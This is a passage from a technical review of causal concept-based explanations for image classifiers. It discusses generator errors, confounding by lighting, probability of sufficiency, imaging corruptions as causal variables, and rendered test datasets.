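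Redrawing an image can also change its score even if the concept stays the same. Suppose a photograph with headlights scores 0.80, a redrawn version with headlights scores 0.70, and a redrawn version without them scores 0.60. Comparing the original with the version without headlights gives an effect of 0.20, but half of that comes from redrawing. If the original had no headlights, the same loss would make their effect look too small. Averaging over a collection balanced between photographs with and without headlights partly cancels these errors, but an explanation of a single photograph keeps the full error. Comparing the two redrawn versions would avoid the problem.

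Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022) point out in *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces* that autoencoders tend to lose detail in complex images. Grain is fine detail, so an autoencoder is likely to smooth it out when it redraws a grainy photograph. Comparing the original with the redrawn image would then mix the effect of the concept with the effect of removing noise.

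Goyal and colleagues propose two checks on the generator. The estimated effect should be large for the class label itself and zero for a dummy concept assigned at random. On coloured digits, it was 0.152 for the label, out of a maximum of 0.2, and 0.003 for the dummy. They warn that passing does not prove an estimate correct. The second check is particularly easy to pass, because a random dummy is unrelated to anything in the images, so the generator would not learn to change the lighting along with it. A better check would use a concept that is correlated with lighting but that the classifier is known to ignore, like the colour of the bars.

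*A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (2026) describes another test, which uses an image editor to remove a concept from a class's images. It measures how much the concept's importance changes, first using real example pictures of the concept and then using generated ones. If the two changes differ, the generated pictures don't represent the concept in the same way as the real ones.

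### Changes that cause other changes

In the snow example, lighting and snow were related because of when people take photographs. But snow also reflects light. If that were why 80% of the snow images are bright instead of 30%, making it snow would raise the average score by 0.30, which is the total effect of snow. The direct effect, measured with the lighting held fixed, would still be 0. Judging whether the classifier uses snow requires the direct effect, while predicting what it will do on a snowy day requires the total effect.

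In *Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution*, Parafita and Vitrià (2019) calculate total effects from an explicit causal graph. They train a small network for each factor in the graph to predict that factor's distribution from its causes. To explain a photograph, they infer the random variation consistent with it, set one factor to a new value, and recompute only the factors that depend on the one they changed. An image generator then draws the result, and the classifier scores it. They repeat this several times and average the scores to get the effect for that photograph.

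The generator must show the new factor values and preserve everything about the original image that the graph leaves out, and these requirements can conflict. A simple limit on pixel changes doesn't work, because a legitimate edit can alter many pixels. Parafita and Vitrià concluded that the generators available in 2019 were not good enough.

Alipour and colleagues use a pretrained generator, which need not have seen the classifier's data, and train a small network to shift the generator's latent code so that a chosen attribute changes. Other attributes often change too, which Alipour and colleagues regard as a strength because the resulting faces are more realistic. But this is a strength only if the attributes cause one another. A generator would learn to change snow and brightness together whether snow brightened the scene or photographers preferred to shoot snow on sunny days.

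### Concepts that nobody recorded

A graph can include only recorded factors. Gao and Chen (2024), in *MCCE*, show that missing concepts can bias the estimated effects of the others, and propose pseudo-concepts to compensate. They take a network's representation of each input, subtract everything the recorded concepts can predict, and use the remainder as extra variables in a linear model of the classifier's score.

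The test used restaurant reviews, not images. People had rewritten the reviews to change one concept at a time, such as food or service, which gave approximate values for the true effects. With two of the four concepts hidden and BERT as the language model, the method's error was 1.02. The error was 1.29 for a model that used only the recorded concepts and 1.01 for an existing method that learns from the rewritten reviews.

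The snow example suggests that pseudo-concepts don't remove the bias itself. The classifier's score is 0.3 + 0.6 × brightness, where brightness is 1 for bright images and 0 for dark ones. If nobody records brightness, the best prediction of it from snow is 0.3 + 0.5 × snow. Calling the remainder r, the score becomes

0.3 + 0.6 × (0.3 + 0.5 × snow + r) = 0.48 + 0.30 × snow + 0.6 × r.

The pseudo-concept r captures part of the lighting, but snow keeps its false effect of 0.30 because, in any least-squares fit, adding variables that are uncorrelated with the recorded concepts doesn't change the weights of those concepts. The results on the reviews probably improve for a different reason. The method subtracts a review's actual score from the predicted score of its altered version, and the pseudo-concepts make that prediction fit the individual review better. Correcting the effect of snow would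 still require recording the lighting.

### The probability that a change is sufficient

Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, ask how often changing a concept would change the classifier's answer. For a concept C that is absent and an answer y that the classifier did not give, the probability of sufficiency is

PS = P(the answer would be y under do(C = 1) | C = 0 and the answer is not y).

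One study used StarGAN to edit celebrity portraits and tested a classifier that labels people as young or old. Adding grey hair changed the label for 31.8% of the people without grey hair whom the classifier had labelled young. Adding glasses did so for 0.2%. Grey hair changed the label far more often for men (58.0%) than for women (18.1%).

The overall figure therefore depends on the proportions of men and women in the collection. The test contained 519 such men and 986 such women. With equal numbers, the same classifier and edits would have given 38%. This is the same interaction problem as with lighting, and reporting the groups separately also solves it here.

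For a second classifier, which labels people as attractive, the results disagreed sharply with TCAV. Arched eyebrows had a TCAV score of 0.995 for women, but adding them changed the label from unattractive to attractive for only 3.4% of women, and removing them changed it to attractive for 8.5%. The first result could mean that the eyebrows had a small positive effect that rarely changed a label, but the second is not what TCAV would lead one to expect. Bjøru and colleagues suggest that correlated concepts influenced the TCAV score.

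Generator errors affect these figures too. StarGAN produced poorer portraits with grey hair, perhaps because few training portraits had it, and Bjøru and colleagues acknowledge that this may have contributed to the changed labels. They checked by eye that edits replaced the old concept completely and changed nothing else. They also needed a causal graph of the concepts, and used a language model to help decide the directions of its arrows. The probability that putting make-up on young women labelled unattractive would change the classifier's label was 0.410 with the graph and 0.353 when they treated all concepts as independent.

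A probability of sufficiency may also be less stable under poor lighting than an average effect. Suppose a concept adds 0.1 to every score and the label changes at 0.5. Adding the concept then changes the label only for photographs that score between 0.4 and 0.5. If 30 of 100 photographs score in that range at noon and 10 of 100 at dusk, the probability falls from 0.30 to 0.10, although the concept still adds 0.1. Reporting both the probability and the average effect would show whether the concept's effect had changed or only the photographs' distance from the 0.5 threshold.

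### Noise and blur as variables

The methods so far change concepts but not imaging conditions. *A Causal View on Robustness of Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhang and Li, 2020) also adds nuisances such as lighting, position and viewing angle to the causal graph, and treats a noisy or shifted image as the result of an intervention.

*A Causal Framework for Aligning Image Quality Metrics and Deep Neural Network Robustness* (Drenkow and Unberath, 2025) gives a causal graph for imaging conditions. Lighting, focal length, aperture, exposure and weather cause the image, which determines the classifier's prediction and any measure of image quality. For the corruptions of Hendrycks and Dietterich, the clean image, the type of corruption and its severity replace these conditions. One can then use do(·) to set blur to severity 3, just as one sets a concept.

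Grouping explanations by recorded conditions, such as lighting and pose, is safer than grouping them by the measured quality of each photograph. Drenkow and Unberath found that four common quality measures hardly predicted whether a classifier would be right about an image. The measures scored between 0.48 and 0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

In real cameras, these conditions influence one another. In dim light, a photographer can open the aperture, lengthen the exposure or raise the ISO setting. A wider aperture blurs objects away from the focal distance, a longer exposure causes motion blur, and a higher ISO adds noise. Drenkow, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness*, therefore measured how each factor affects accuracy in images with several corruptions at once. They invented ten causal graphs of five corruptions each and generated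 50,000 ImageNet pictures from each graph.

For ResNet-50, shot noise lowered accuracy by 19.0 percentage points on its own, but by 13.6 points in one of the graphs and 3.6 in another. The classifier may already be less accurate on blurred or low-contrast images, so noise has less accuracy to remove. The effect of noise therefore depends on the other faults in the image, just as the effect of a concept can depend on the lighting. Adding one corruption at a time to clean photographs may therefore be a poor test of a classifier's stability with a camera that produces several together.

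Drenkow and colleagues also estimated these effects from the mixed images, without intervening on any factor. With the correct causal graph, their estimates were off by less than one percentage point on average, and leaving out up to four arrows added less than half a point to the average error. They had to simulate conditions because public image datasets rarely include camera settings.

Both studies measure how noise affects accuracy, not explanations. The formula for CaCE under a fixed condition can be used to measure how noise changes the effect of a concept. For headlights, it would be enough to add noise to both images of a pair, one with headlights and one without.

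### Rendered scenes

Computer graphics avoids most of the generator's errors, because a program can remove a headlight from a three-dimensional model without changing the scene's lighting, the camera or the rest of the car. The closest existing study, *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023), uses rendered images of 50 invented bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. Lighting, viewpoint and background vary at random. The training images include birds with missing parts, so an image of a bird without a beak falls within the training distribution.

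Hesse and colleagues removed one part at a time from each test image and recorded how far the class score fell. They ranked the five parts by this true effect and compared that ranking with the one from each explanation. None of the 24 combinations of network and explanation method matched the true ranking well. Grad-CAM, the steadiest method under noise in FASS, tended to miss parts that mattered, perhaps because the parts are small and its map is coarse. Integrated Gradients, which is much less steady, had the best overall score among methods that work with different kinds of network.

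Hesse and colleagues varied the lighting and viewpoint but did not report part effects separately for each condition. They compared viewpoints for one method, which explains the difference between two birds by swapping patches between their images until the class changes. When the birds differed in one part and were shown from the same viewpoint, an average of 1.65 swaps per pair matched patches with no part in common, such as an eye and a neck. When the viewpoints differed, the average was 1.3. Changing the viewpoint therefore did not increase the number of mismatched swaps, but without the total number of swaps, we can't tell whether it increased their share.

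Other rendered datasets contain what is needed to measure these effects but were built for other purposes. *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) introduces PseudoKitchens, a set of realistic kitchen scenes with exact concept labels and varied lighting and camera positions, for training and testing concept-based models. *RobustCLEVR* (2023) samples blur, noise and glare from a causal graph, but measures how well networks separate objects. *SpatialCast* (2026) changes the light, the object's rotation and the camera, one or two at a time, and the task is to choose which of four pictures shows the correct result.

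No published study seems to have measured the effects of concepts on an image classifier at fixed settings of lighting and pose, though one may exist. Rendering time is not a serious obstacle. *Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?* (2026) reports rendering 5,500 images in about ten hours on one graphics processor. An experiment with 100 car models, three kinds of lighting and eight angles, with every combination rendered both with and without headlights, would need 4,800 images, and one could add sensor noise afterwards.

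In such an experiment, removing the headlights from a parked car with its lights off would change no pixel in a view from behind, so their true effect there is exactly zero and an explanation should assign them no effect. From the front, the true effect at each noise level would show whether a change in the explanation reflects a change in the classifier's response. A classifier trained on photographs may respond differently to rendered cars, so a few of the comparisons would be worth repeating with photographs of a real car with its headlights covered and uncovered.
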